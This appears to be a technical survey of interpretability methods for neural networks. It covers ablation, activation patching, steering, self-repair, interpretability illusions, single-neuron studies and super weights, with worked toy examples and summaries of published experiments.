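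A component of a network is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if supplying it produces the behaviour. Ablation tests necessity and steering tests sufficiency. Patching can test either, depending on the direction of copying. Heimersheim and Nanda call a prompt that produces the behaviour clean, and an altered prompt that doesn't produce it corrupted. Copying a component's value from the corrupted run into the clean run tests whether the behaviour depends on that component, while copying from clean to corrupted tests whether the component alone can restore the behaviour.

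Corrupting a component and restoring it can give opposite answers about whether it matters. Suppose component C is active only when both A and B are. Corrupting either A or B switches C off, so both are necessary, but restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of them, restoring either A or B switches it on, and corrupting only one leaves it on. Real networks have redundant parts like this, including some that become active only when others fail, so an ablation that has no effect doesn't prove that the component normally does nothing.

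Sufficiency is easier to show the closer a component is to the output. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron activates on the combination and raises the score of "Prize". Restoring the neuron's clean value brings back "Prize" even if the head and both words remain corrupted, because that value already contains the result of the earlier steps. This is another reason to require that a pivotal variable be upstream of the output.

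Another invented network, C, shows how steering can succeed with a direction that the network doesn't rely on. Its input x is a list of 100 numbers, each normally 0 or 1, which we can think of as an activation from earlier layers. Hidden unit i computes 2·max(0, xᵢ − 0.5), which is 1 when xᵢ is 1 and 0 when xᵢ is 0. The output is the sum of the hidden units, so the network counts the ones. We test the direction u = (1, …, 1)/10 by changing x.

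When every input is 0, the output is 0. Adding 10u changes every input to 1 and raises the output to 100, because it turns on all 100 hidden units, each of which responds to its own input. Steering along u therefore has a large effect, but projecting it out can barely change the output. Suppose one input is 1 and the rest are 0, so the output is 1. The projection of this input vector onto u is 0.1, so projecting out u subtracts 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 from every entry. The 1 becomes 0.99, and its hidden unit gives 2 × 0.49 = 0.98. The zeros become −0.01, and their hidden units still give 0. The output falls only from 1 to 0.98, whereas setting the one nonzero entry to 0 would bring it to 0.

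Joshi and colleagues say that successful steering identifies a way to control a model, which may or may not be a variable the model uses. They looked at 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as going beyond what the experiments had shown. Before calling a steering direction a real variable, they would want evidence that it works on different kinds of input, affects only the concept it is supposed to represent, and combines sensibly with other changes. They also warn that an average effect over many prompts doesn't establish that a component was necessary for any particular answer.

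### Controls

The most basic control is to add a random vector of the same length. In network C, adding a random vector of length 10 to the all-zero input raises about 31 of the 100 entries above 0.5, and the output increases to about 40. A vector of the same length along u increases the output to 100, but a good part of that effect comes from the size of the change.

DAS needs a similar check because it searches so many possible rotations. Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks with random parameters, which answered the equality task correctly only half the time. DAS did no better than chance on small networks, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layers were far larger than the input, because these networks had enough random structure for it to exploit. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that DAS sets aside part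 of the activation for whatever has no effect on the behaviour, so it doesn't have to assign a meaning to every dimension.

A dose-response test varies the strength of the push. Adding αu to network C's all-zero input has no effect until α reaches 5, after which the output rises by 20 for each further unit, reaching 100 at α = 10. Because only large pushes work, it helps to compare them with the direction's normal range. On inputs with a single 1, the projection onto u is always 0.1, while steering raised it to 10.

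Researchers should also test on held-out inputs, which they didn't use to find the direction. If someone studied network C only with all 100 entries set to 1, projecting out u would take the output from 100 to 0, and u would seem indispensable, even though tests on the single-1 inputs show that it isn't.

Finally, an intervention can change the intended behaviour by damaging the model. To check for this, researchers compare the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts before and after the intervention, often with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

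KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

Here p is a token's original probability, q is its new one, and the sum runs over all tokens. The KL divergence is zero if the probabilities don't change. If two tokens each start at 50%, a shift to about 52–48 gives a KL divergence of 0.001, and a shift to about 72–28 gives 0.11.

### A protocol with six tests

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, combines these controls into a single protocol. An intervention in this framework has a few sites, such as individual attention heads, with a direction and a strength for each. It earns a control certificate if it meets three conditions:

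‖q − F‖/‖q‖ ≤ ε, L ≤ δ, E ≤ κ

In the first condition, q lists the changes the researcher wants in the model's scores on each prompt, and F lists the changes the intervention achieves. The ratio is 0 if the intervention hits every target exactly and 1 if it changes nothing, and it can exceed 1 if the intervention moves the scores further from their targets. L is the average change on unrelated prompts, and E is the average squared size of the vectors added. Zhang's reference limits are ε = 0.4, δ = 0.001 and κ = 2.

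The protocol measures six properties separately:

| Property | What the researcher does | Standard in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Apply the intervention at its normal strength | At most 40% of the gap to the target remains |
| Signed reversal | Apply its opposite to the target input | The result is at least twice as far from the target's normal output as from the source's |
| Dose response | Try ten strengths, from −1 to 2 times normal | Strength and progress have a rank correlation of at least 0.95 |
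| Feedback controllability | Adjust only the overall strength to reach several requested scores | The average score ends within 0.3 of the request (0.1 for refusal) |
| Off-target preservation | Measure KL divergence on 32 other prompts | At most 0.001 |
| Held-out reuse | Apply the sites, or the whole intervention, to new prompts | No common threshold |

Zhang tested interventions at no more than eight sites on the Mary-and-John task and positive or negative sentiment in GPT-2 small, multiple-choice questions in the humanities and in STEM subjects in Qwen3-4B, and refusal in Qwen3-1.7B. In the main question-answering experiments, the sites were up to eight of 1,152 attention heads. The selection methods use the Jacobian to estimate the effect of intervening at each candidate site, pick a small set, and then fit the strengths of the interventions. The results below come from Coverage-Driver,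 a method that favours sites that help with prompts the earlier choices haven't covered.

Researchers compute the directions in two ways. In one condition, each test prompt gets its own direction, the difference between its activation and its target partner's. For a question, the partner is the same question with two answer options exchanged. Adding this difference at strength 1 is activation patching, so the researcher needs the partner's activation in advance. In the other condition, every prompt gets the same direction, averaged over the training pairs. Only this condition tests a variable that someone could find once and reuse.

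| Task | Direction | Reached target | Reversed | Ordered dose response | Requested scores reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | Prompt's own | 8/8 | 8/8 | 5/8 | 46/48 |
| Humanities | Averaged | 0/8 | 0/8 | 5/8 | 8/48 |
| STEM | Prompt's own | 8/8 | 8/8 | 6/8 | 47/48 |
| STEM | Averaged | 0/8 | 0/8 | 4/8 | 7/48 |
| Sentiment | Prompt's own | 8/8 | 8/8 | not scored | not tested |
| Sentiment | Averaged | 0/8 | 0/8 | not scored | not tested |
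| Refusal | Prompt's own | 0/8 | 0/8 | 8/8 | 21/40 |
| Refusal | Averaged | 0/8 | 0/8 | 8/8 | 21/40 |

The counts out of 8 are for runs with different random seeds. The last column includes target scores that the model already met before any intervention (6 of 48 for humanities, 3 of 48 for STEM and 10 of 40 for refusal). The averaged directions therefore helped the model meet almost no additional targets on the humanities and STEM questions. In the STEM runs that failed the dose-response test, a stronger push reliably moved the model the wrong way.

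One likely reason is that the averaged direction mixes different changes. Moving the correct answer from A to C probably requires a different push than moving it from D to B, and an average of many such pushes may not help with any one of these changes.

In a separate experiment, Zhang kept the chosen sites but fitted new strengths to new questions, again using each question's own direction. This recovered 99.5% of the desired change in the average score for humanities and 94% for STEM, compared with 3% and 4% when the whole intervention stayed fixed. Refitting the strengths at randomly chosen sites recovered about 75%, so much of the success came from the extra information about the test questions rather than from a good choice of sites.

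The Mary-and-John interventions reached their targets and reversed in all ten runs, but Zhang tested them on the same prompts used to fit them. On new prompts, with the sites and strengths fixed, Coverage-Driver recovered only about 30%, even though the direction still came from each prompt.

An average score isn't enough, because pushing some prompts too far and others not far enough can produce a good average without controlling any of them well. For sentiment, the averaged direction recovered 94% of the desired change in the average, but the remaining error on individual prompts was about 75% of the original gap.

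In every run, refusal moved consistently in one direction as strength increased, but at normal strength about 80% of the gap remained. Zhang measured refusal by comparing the probabilities of first words such as "Sorry" and "Sure", so these results don't show whether the model would have refused. When Zhang let the model write 16 tokens, it was still reasoning each time and hadn't begun an answer.

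No Coverage-Driver intervention met the off-target limit in any run. Average KL divergence was 0.11 for humanities, 0.13 for STEM, 0.011 for sentiment and 0.009 for refusal. The humanities and STEM figures are hard to interpret because the "unrelated" prompts were also multiple-choice questions, and the intervention pushed each one based on its own swapped options. Another selection method met the limit for refusal in four of eight runs, but it left about 93% of the gap to the target unclosed.

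Zhang's experiments don't show that any intervention met all three conditions for the certificate. The fitting procedure for questions and refusal had no separate limit on the size of the push and no penalty for off-target changes, and Zhang reports the six properties individually rather than testing the conditions together.

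## When do these tests mislead?

Removing a component may have little effect even though the network normally relies on it. An intervention can also mislead by changing a direction that the network doesn't normally use, since this may still have a large effect.

### When other parts make up for the loss

The best-known early example is from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which traced how GPT-2 small picks the right name in the Mary-and-John task. Three attention heads attend to "Mary" and copy it towards the output. When the researchers ablated all three at once, the gap between the scores of "Mary" and "John" shrank by only 5%, because other heads had started copying the name, an effect researchers call self-repair.

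Suppose a network has two redundant parts, A and B. Each outputs 1 when it works and 0 when ablated, and the network's answer is the larger of the two outputs.

| Ablated | A | B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating A or B alone has no effect, so a researcher might dismiss both, even though together they carry the whole answer. The researcher would discover this by ablation only by removing both at once, and GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, not counting larger groups.

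Wang and colleagues looked for missing copies by removing the same heads from their circuit and from the full model. If a circuit contained only one of two copies, removing that copy would break the circuit, but the full model would still answer correctly. Removing random groups of heads exposed no large difference between their 26-head circuit and the model. They then searched for groups that would expose one. Removing the groups they found made the circuit's score gap differ from the model's by up to 87% of the original gap, which showed that the model had ways of doing the task that the circuit lacked.

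Redundancy also makes automated searches for circuits unstable. If A and B are redundant, a search that prunes one connection at a time may discard whichever it tests first, because nothing changes, and then keep the other, because the behavior now depends on it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five small models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits differed, even between repeated runs with the same kind of token. But the connections that most of them shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model.

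Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the predicted token's score if everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much the score changes when researchers ablate the layer and let the later layers recompute.

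Ablating a layer should lower the predicted token's score by at least as much as the layer directly adds, since the ablation also deprives later layers of information. For most layers and prompts, the score fell by less. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some late MLPs that normally lower the score lowered it less. Around the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score, so a layer that directly adds 1 point would seem to add only 0.3.

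The MLPs' part in this doesn't require a backup. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes a component that adds x to a score and a later one that reacts by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the earlier component also removes the reaction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. The earlier component's importance is therefore x if we measure what it contributes, but 0.3x if we measure what the network would lose without it.

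Rushing and Nanda also extended the earlier work to ordinary text and to single heads in several model families. They found self-repair throughout, but it was partial and erratic. For the same head, it could be nearly absent on one token and so strong on another that the model's prediction improved.

Some of it was a side effect of rescaling. Before computing its scores, a model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything that remains gets bigger. If the head directly added D to a score z, and no other component reacts, the score changes by

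(S/S′ − 1)z − (S/S′)D

If z = 15, D = 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the head looks less than half as important as it is. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average. With zero ablation, rescaling sometimes raised the score of a token that the ablated head had been promoting.

Ablation can still be useful because the remaining components usually compensate for only part of what was removed. A few components also matter far more than the rest, so the most important ones still tend to stand out. Researchers are more likely to misjudge borderline components.

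More recent models also cancel changes during normal operation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between the two contributions averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. They estimated that the next layer would entirely cancel a small change along some directions.

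This could make a real variable look unresponsive to steering. Patrawala and colleagues suggest it may be why steering often needs large pushes, but they didn't test that. The pattern was absent in GPT-2, so it doesn't explain the backup heads there.

### Patches that wake a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a patch can succeed along a direction that the network doesn't use. Their simplest example is a network that takes a number x and computes three hidden values:

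h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x, which reaches it through h₃. The output doesn't depend on h₁. It would change if h₂ changed, but h₂ is zero on every input.

Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in values from a run on x = 5. Patching h₁ alone or h₂ alone leaves the output at 1, but patching along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the two, changes it to 5. The runs' hidden values, (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), have projections onto v that differ by 4/√2, so the patch adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0). The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5. This happens because the patch transfers part of the difference in h₁, which has no effect on the output, to h₂, which does.

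Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to search one MLP layer for a direction representing which name comes first, then patched along it between sentences with the names in opposite orders. This removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, but patching the layer's entire activation increased that preference by 8%.

The layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation can't affect anything later. When the researchers removed the part of their direction that lay in those dimensions, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. They also tried a direction in the residual stream, where the same check lowered the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. (Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.) They concluded that the residual-stream direction represents name order.

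Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed DAS, and they regard such results as facts about how networks represent information. They also point out that the check can reject a good direction. In the toy network, the output responds only to the direction (0, 2, 1). The part of h₃'s direction that lies along it is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this shorter vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8. So h₃ fails the check, even though everyone agrees that it carries x.

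The suspicious direction v does better, reaching 2.6. If we first rescale the shortened vectors to length 1, both directions give 5. Either way, the check can't identify the right direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer could give v the role of h₃.

The two groups also disagree about GPT-2. Patching the MLP direction removed nearly half of the model's preference for the right name but changed its answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. They note that lowering the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% would also remove about half of the preference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that several components often contribute to the same signal, so removing nearly half the preference through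 one component is significant even if it rarely changes the answer.

For finding pivotal variables, the comparison with the whole layer matters more than the label. Replacing all of that layer's activations with their actual values from the other sentence didn't move the answer the right way. So the model probably doesn't normally use this direction to pass on name order, unless the layer contains two signals that always cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider such cancellation possible but implausible.

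Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison into a general rule. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations and w the gradient of the output, which is one row of the Jacobian. To first order, patching the whole activation changes the output by w·Δ, while patching along a direction d changes it by

(w·d)(d·Δ)

The sum of this quantity over a full set of perpendicular directions equals the effect of the whole patch. So one direction can have a larger effect than the whole patch only if the others together move the output the opposite way.

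For example, let Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). The whole patch has an effect of 1, and so does patching along Δ. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and patching along the direction perpendicular to that one has an effect of −0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect than the whole patch because patching along it also changes the activation's second coordinate, which is the same for both inputs.

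DAS training usually rewards larger effects, so it tends to find directions like this. On movie reviews in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a DAS direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across 14 models, DAS directions at this point had a larger effect than the whole patch on almost all tasks. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, to match the effect of the whole patch, most of the excess disappeared. Makelov and colleagues' residual-stream direction scored 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for patching the full residual stream. By the same reasoning, the higher score doesn't show that the direction isolates name order more cleanly.

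### Activations that no input produces

In the toy network, the patch worked by creating the hidden vector (3, 2, 1), although h₂ is zero on every real input. The network's response to such a vector was never tested during training. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found that their patch likewise made the MLP layer write a strong signal about name order that it doesn't normally write.

Using only values from real inputs doesn't fully solve this, because the combination of values can still be new. Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced the activations at two words of a movie review, the adjective and the verb, with their values from a review of the opposite sentiment. In the model Pythia-410m, this moved the answer about 20% further than switching to the other review altogether. Each replacement value came from a real review, but the model had never had to combine activations from two different reviews.

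The risk of being misled is greatest when an intervention succeeds, because success is easily mistaken for an explanation. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the rescaling fixed during an ablation. Each precaution removes one known source of error, but neither guarantees an activation that the network would naturally produce.

### When the mapping does the computing

DAS allows only rotations when it looks for a program's variables in a network. A more flexible mapping might find variables that don't lie along straight directions. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves, under fairly mild assumptions, that researchers can align any network perfectly with any algorithm if they allow any mapping at all.

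If the mapping from a network's activations to an algorithm's variables is unrestricted, a test can show a perfect match even when the mapping, rather than the network, computes a variable. For example, a network might store a whole number n in its activation and never check whether n is prime. An unrestricted mapping can read n, compute whether it is prime, and present the result as a variable. When a researcher changes this variable, the mapping can produce a new activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm would give.

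Roughly, the proof requires that different inputs produce different activations and that some activation leads to each answer. The network doesn't have to be good at the task. Sutter and colleagues got 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the Mary-and-John task with language models whose parameters were still random.

This doesn't invalidate results from DAS, because a rotation can compute much less on its own. But it does mean that a perfect score is informative only if the mapping is restricted, and the usual restriction assumes that the network represents its variables linearly. DAS may miss a real variable if that assumption is wrong, but researchers who drop the assumption may find variables that aren't there. Testing on new inputs helps expose mappings that have memorised their examples, though a mapping that has learned the task itself could still pass.

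### Detecting something without controlling it

A direction may also show exactly what a model has detected but be useless for changing what the model does. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (June 2026), Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues studied how Gemma 2-2B-it, a small model from 2024, answers questions about things that don't exist, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" The model made up an answer about 70% of the time.

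The model's activations perfectly separated 50 invented entities from 50 real ones. The researchers added the difference between the two groups' means to the activations, hoping the model would refuse more often. Instead, it refused less often and made up more answers.

They also built a direction by hand from the unembedding matrix, averaging the rows for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" and subtracting the average for confident ones such as "The". Adding this direction reduced made-up answers from about 70% to about 40%, with no refusals on the 50 real questions. This is useful, but the direction directly makes the first words of a cautious answer more likely, so it is closer to an output score than to an upstream variable for "this doesn't exist".

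The hand-built direction was nearly at right angles to the difference in means, although both separated the two groups almost perfectly. Many directions can detect the same thing, just as unrelated directions can sometimes steer the same behaviour. When Galeone and colleagues removed the component along the hand-built direction, the model still predicted "Nor", the start of "Norlandia", with almost the same probability. They think the information about whether the entity exists had little influence on the output because a much stronger process was copying the entity's name.

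Their example of successful control has a similar weakness. The model normally put code-block markers around JSON data. A direction computed from the unembedding rows for an opening brace and for the marker could detect this behavior and eliminate it. But that direction measures the difference between the scores of the two tokens as possible next tokens, so its success is unsurprising. A second direction, computed from activations with and without the markers, was nearly perpendicular to the first one.

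*When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning* (Huang and Qi, 2026) found another gap between detection and control. The study compared models that write out their reasoning with versions that do part of it silently, by feeding an activation back in as the next input. Information about sentiment, political stance and truthfulness was easy to read from the silent steps. But steering at the last silent step had 27 to 70 times less effect on the next word than steering at the matching written step in versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and 9 to 14 times less in versions of Llama-2-7B.

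In a related test, the strongest push moved the silent activations slightly further along the relevant direction than it moved the written ones, so the pushes weren't simply too weak. Huang and Qi suggest that the change fails to carry over when the model switches back to producing words. But the silent and written versions also have different parameters, so the way of reasoning may not be the only cause.

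Both results fit Shafran and Geva's view that a push works only if it lines up with something the later layers respond to.

### What lesions miss in a microprocessor

An ablation may correctly identify a necessary part and still explain very little. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied methods from neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles. Engineers designed this chip, so people know how it works and can judge whether the methods recover the right explanation.

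The researchers disabled a microprocessor's roughly 3,500 transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. Each of these helps with some elementary operation, such as adding binary digits, and one game happens to depend on it in a way that the others don't. Someone who knew only the test results might wrongly conclude that some transistors are specifically for running Donkey Kong.

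The lesion results were accurate, but they described the chip in the wrong terms. An engineer would explain what a game is doing by referring to quantities such as the number in a register, a small store made of many transistors. The same register may hold a score at one moment and a character's position the next. Removing transistors one by one doesn't reveal any of this. A researcher would need to guess what the number represents, change it and check whether the game changes as predicted.

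## Do single neurons or weights control behaviour?

Researchers can lesion a neural network much as Jonas and Kording lesioned their chip, by removing one neuron or even one parameter at a time. Single neurons are convenient candidates for pivotal variables because each is already one number, so researchers don't have to search for its direction.

### The sentiment neuron

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes the most famous candidate for a single neuron that controls behaviour. The researchers trained a recurrent network, an older kind of language model that reads text in order and keeps a running summary of it. It was trained only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. One of the summary's 4,096 units tracked whether the text was positive or negative, although nobody had labelled the reviews.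 A threshold on this unit classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units.

Radford and colleagues also used the unit to steer what the network wrote. The network produced positive reviews when they held the unit at 1 and negative ones when they held it at −1, though some of the negative reviews contained positive sentences. They suggested that this one number contained almost everything the network retained about sentiment.

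Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how well a classifier worked without the sentiment neuron. On IMDB, it was 92.28% accurate with all the units, 91.77% without the sentiment neuron and 91.46% with that neuron alone. On a set of shorter film reviews, deleting the neuron raised accuracy slightly, from 91.76% to 91.87%, while using the neuron alone gave only 88.52%. They also trained 1,000 classifiers on random groups of 100 neurons, and most of these were more accurate than the sentiment neuron alone. The other units clearly held plenty of information about sentiment.

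But Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from the classifier's inputs, not from the language model as it ran. Their result shows that the information was redundant, but not whether the model relied on the neuron when writing. To find that out, someone would have to hold the neuron at its average value and check whether a review that starts angrily still ends angrily.

The neuron is better described as representing the sentiment of the current passage than the sentiment of the whole review. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every short review, the accuracy of the classifier using all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. The network's final state mostly reflected the latest words, which makes sense for a model that predicts the next character.

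### Units that matter for one class

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether neurons with an obvious meaning matter more than the rest. They ablated units in three image classifiers, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet). They measured how strongly each unit preferred one class:

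selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.8, and a unit that responds equally to every class scores 0.

A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. The rank correlation between selectivity and the damage from ablation was 0.095 in the digit network. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, although nearly all of this pattern came from the early layers. Networks that depended less on any single unit also did better on new images. Morcos and colleagues warned that explaining a network through its most selective units could be misleading.

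However, they had measured damage over all classes together, which can hide large losses on single classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) showed this in a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing one unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 equally common classes, losing 23 points on one of them lowers the average by 23/365, or 0.06 points.

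For more than half the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The worst of 365 results will look bad after almost any change, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions from the same layer. This hurt the worst-affected class less than removing single units did. A unit's selectivity still didn't predict the overall damage from removing it, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but it did predict the damage to the worst-affected class. *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?* (2019) reports a similar pattern in recurrent language networks, where removing neurons specialised for a label hurt accuracy on that label and removing arbitrary neurons had little effect.

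In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues tested both necessity and sufficiency. In another classifier for the same 365 kinds of place, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on a given class. They then tested how well the network could tell that class from all the others on new images, a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

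For ski resorts, the four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four reduced accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%. Removing the other 492 units instead reduced it only to 77.7%. The other classes behaved similarly. On average, removing a class's top 20 units reduced accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 percentage points.

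Within this layer, about 20 units were nearly necessary and nearly sufficient for recognising one kind of place. But with only the 20 ski-resort units left, the network's accuracy at choosing among all 365 kinds of place fell from 53.3% to 2.1%. This is good evidence that one behaviour can depend on a few variables while the network as a whole needs many.

Bau and colleagues also found units that controlled the output of a network that generates pictures of churches. Turning on 20 "door" units could add a door to a building, and the door's size and style depended on where the researchers turned them on. Turning them on in the sky or on a tree produced no door. The units seem to affect the picture through later layers, which determine what to draw.

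A network may use selective units without needing them. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablating units in a trained network can't show whether training had to make them selective. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos instead penalised selectivity during training. They found that networks don't need to learn selective units, and that selectivity sometimes makes networks perform worse. Networks can presumably represent the same information along directions that involve many units, as in network B.

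### Weights that break the whole model

Some language models have single numbers that matter far more than any of these units. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that when LLaMA2-7B processes a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations at a middle layer are enormous. The largest is around 2,000, while a typical activation is 0.2. The enormous activations occur in two fixed dimensions of the residual stream, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

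Setting these four massive activations to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting four ordinary activations to zero had no effect. But when the researchers set the massive activations to their average values from other texts, accuracy was 68.94%. The model's accuracy depends on these activations being large, but their values barely change from one text to another. Sun and colleagues compare them to a bias, the constant b in y = Wx + b.

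The result depends entirely on whether one uses zero or mean ablation. Morcos and colleagues had seen the opposite in their CIFAR-10 networks, where replacing a unit's activation with its mean did more damage than setting it to zero, so it's worth trying both before calling a component important.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced massive activations to individual parameters, which they call super weights. One parameter in an early MLP of Llama-7B multiplies an already large neuron output and adds the result to the residual stream, which carries it through the later layers. Setting this parameter to zero reduced average accuracy from 70.11% to 35.14% and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model equally uncertain.) Removing the 7,000 largest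 other parameters left accuracy at 69.22% and perplexity at 6.08.

Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81.4% probability. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the massive activation recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the super weight must also act in other ways. Yu and colleagues found no more than six super weights in any model they examined.

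*Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (2024) reports an even more extreme case, in which resetting one normalisation parameter in LLaMA-2-13B to its initial value raised perplexity from 5.865 to 83,224. That parameter belongs to dimension 2100, one of the two dimensions where Sun and colleagues found the same model's massive activations.

Some models are less fragile. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) set massive activations to zero in a wide range of models. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.99 to about 26 million in Mistral-7B, but only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. Replacing the activations with their averages left perplexity unchanged in both.

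Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, 2026) confirmed the collapse in five models using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published. In five other models, they removed the largest parameters and saw no effect. Those models may still have super weights, because the super weight in Llama-7B wasn't its largest parameter.

A super weight is a fixed parameter, so it isn't a pivotal variable, although it resembles one in acting early in the network and having a huge effect that is similar on every input. The activation it produces barely changes from one text to the next, so that activation doesn't indicate whether the text is in Spanish or whether the model is about to refuse. Removing the weight damages nearly everything the model does rather than changing one particular behaviour.

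Training only a model's largest parameters can reduce its accuracy. Subramanian and colleagues trained between 100 and 8,192 of the largest parameters in OLMo-1B on four-option science questions and froze the rest. Accuracy fell from about 61% to 25%, the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen parameters in the same kind of matrix raised it to 64%. Most of the large parameters weren't super weights in the original sense, since Yu and colleagues list only two for this model. Still, the experiment shows that a parameter's size is a bad guide to which parameters to change.

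### Switching on a task with 64 neurons

Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, looked for small groups of neurons that control which task a model carries out. A prompt containing only the word "Ecuador" and a space for an answer doesn't indicate whether the model should name the capital or translate the word into French. Ten solved examples in the prompt usually make this clear. The researchers tried to get the same result without examples by adding fixed amounts to a few neurons.

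Their method, DSI, starts by measuring how the examples change each neuron i:

dᵢ = mean(aᵢ on prompts with ten examples) − mean(aᵢ on prompts with none)

DSI then estimates how much adding dᵢ to the neuron's activation on a prompt without examples would raise the score of the right answer. The estimate is gᵢdᵢ, where gᵢ is the rate at which the score changes with that activation. Raw gradients are noisy in deep networks, so DSI computes gᵢ with a modified gradient that treats some nonlinear steps as constant. The neurons with the largest estimates form the first set.

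This first set isn't very reliable. In one test, Ernst and colleagues sampled from the 16 neurons with the highest estimates, and pushing some of these lowered the right answer's score. The estimates also ignore interactions. Suppose a network copies its input x along two paths and multiplies the copies, so that the output is x². With x = 1, adding 1 to the input raises the output by 3, from 1 to 4, and adding 1 to just one of the copies raises it by 1, from 1 to 2. Making both changes gives 3 × 2 = 6, an increase of 5 rather than 3 + 1 = 4.

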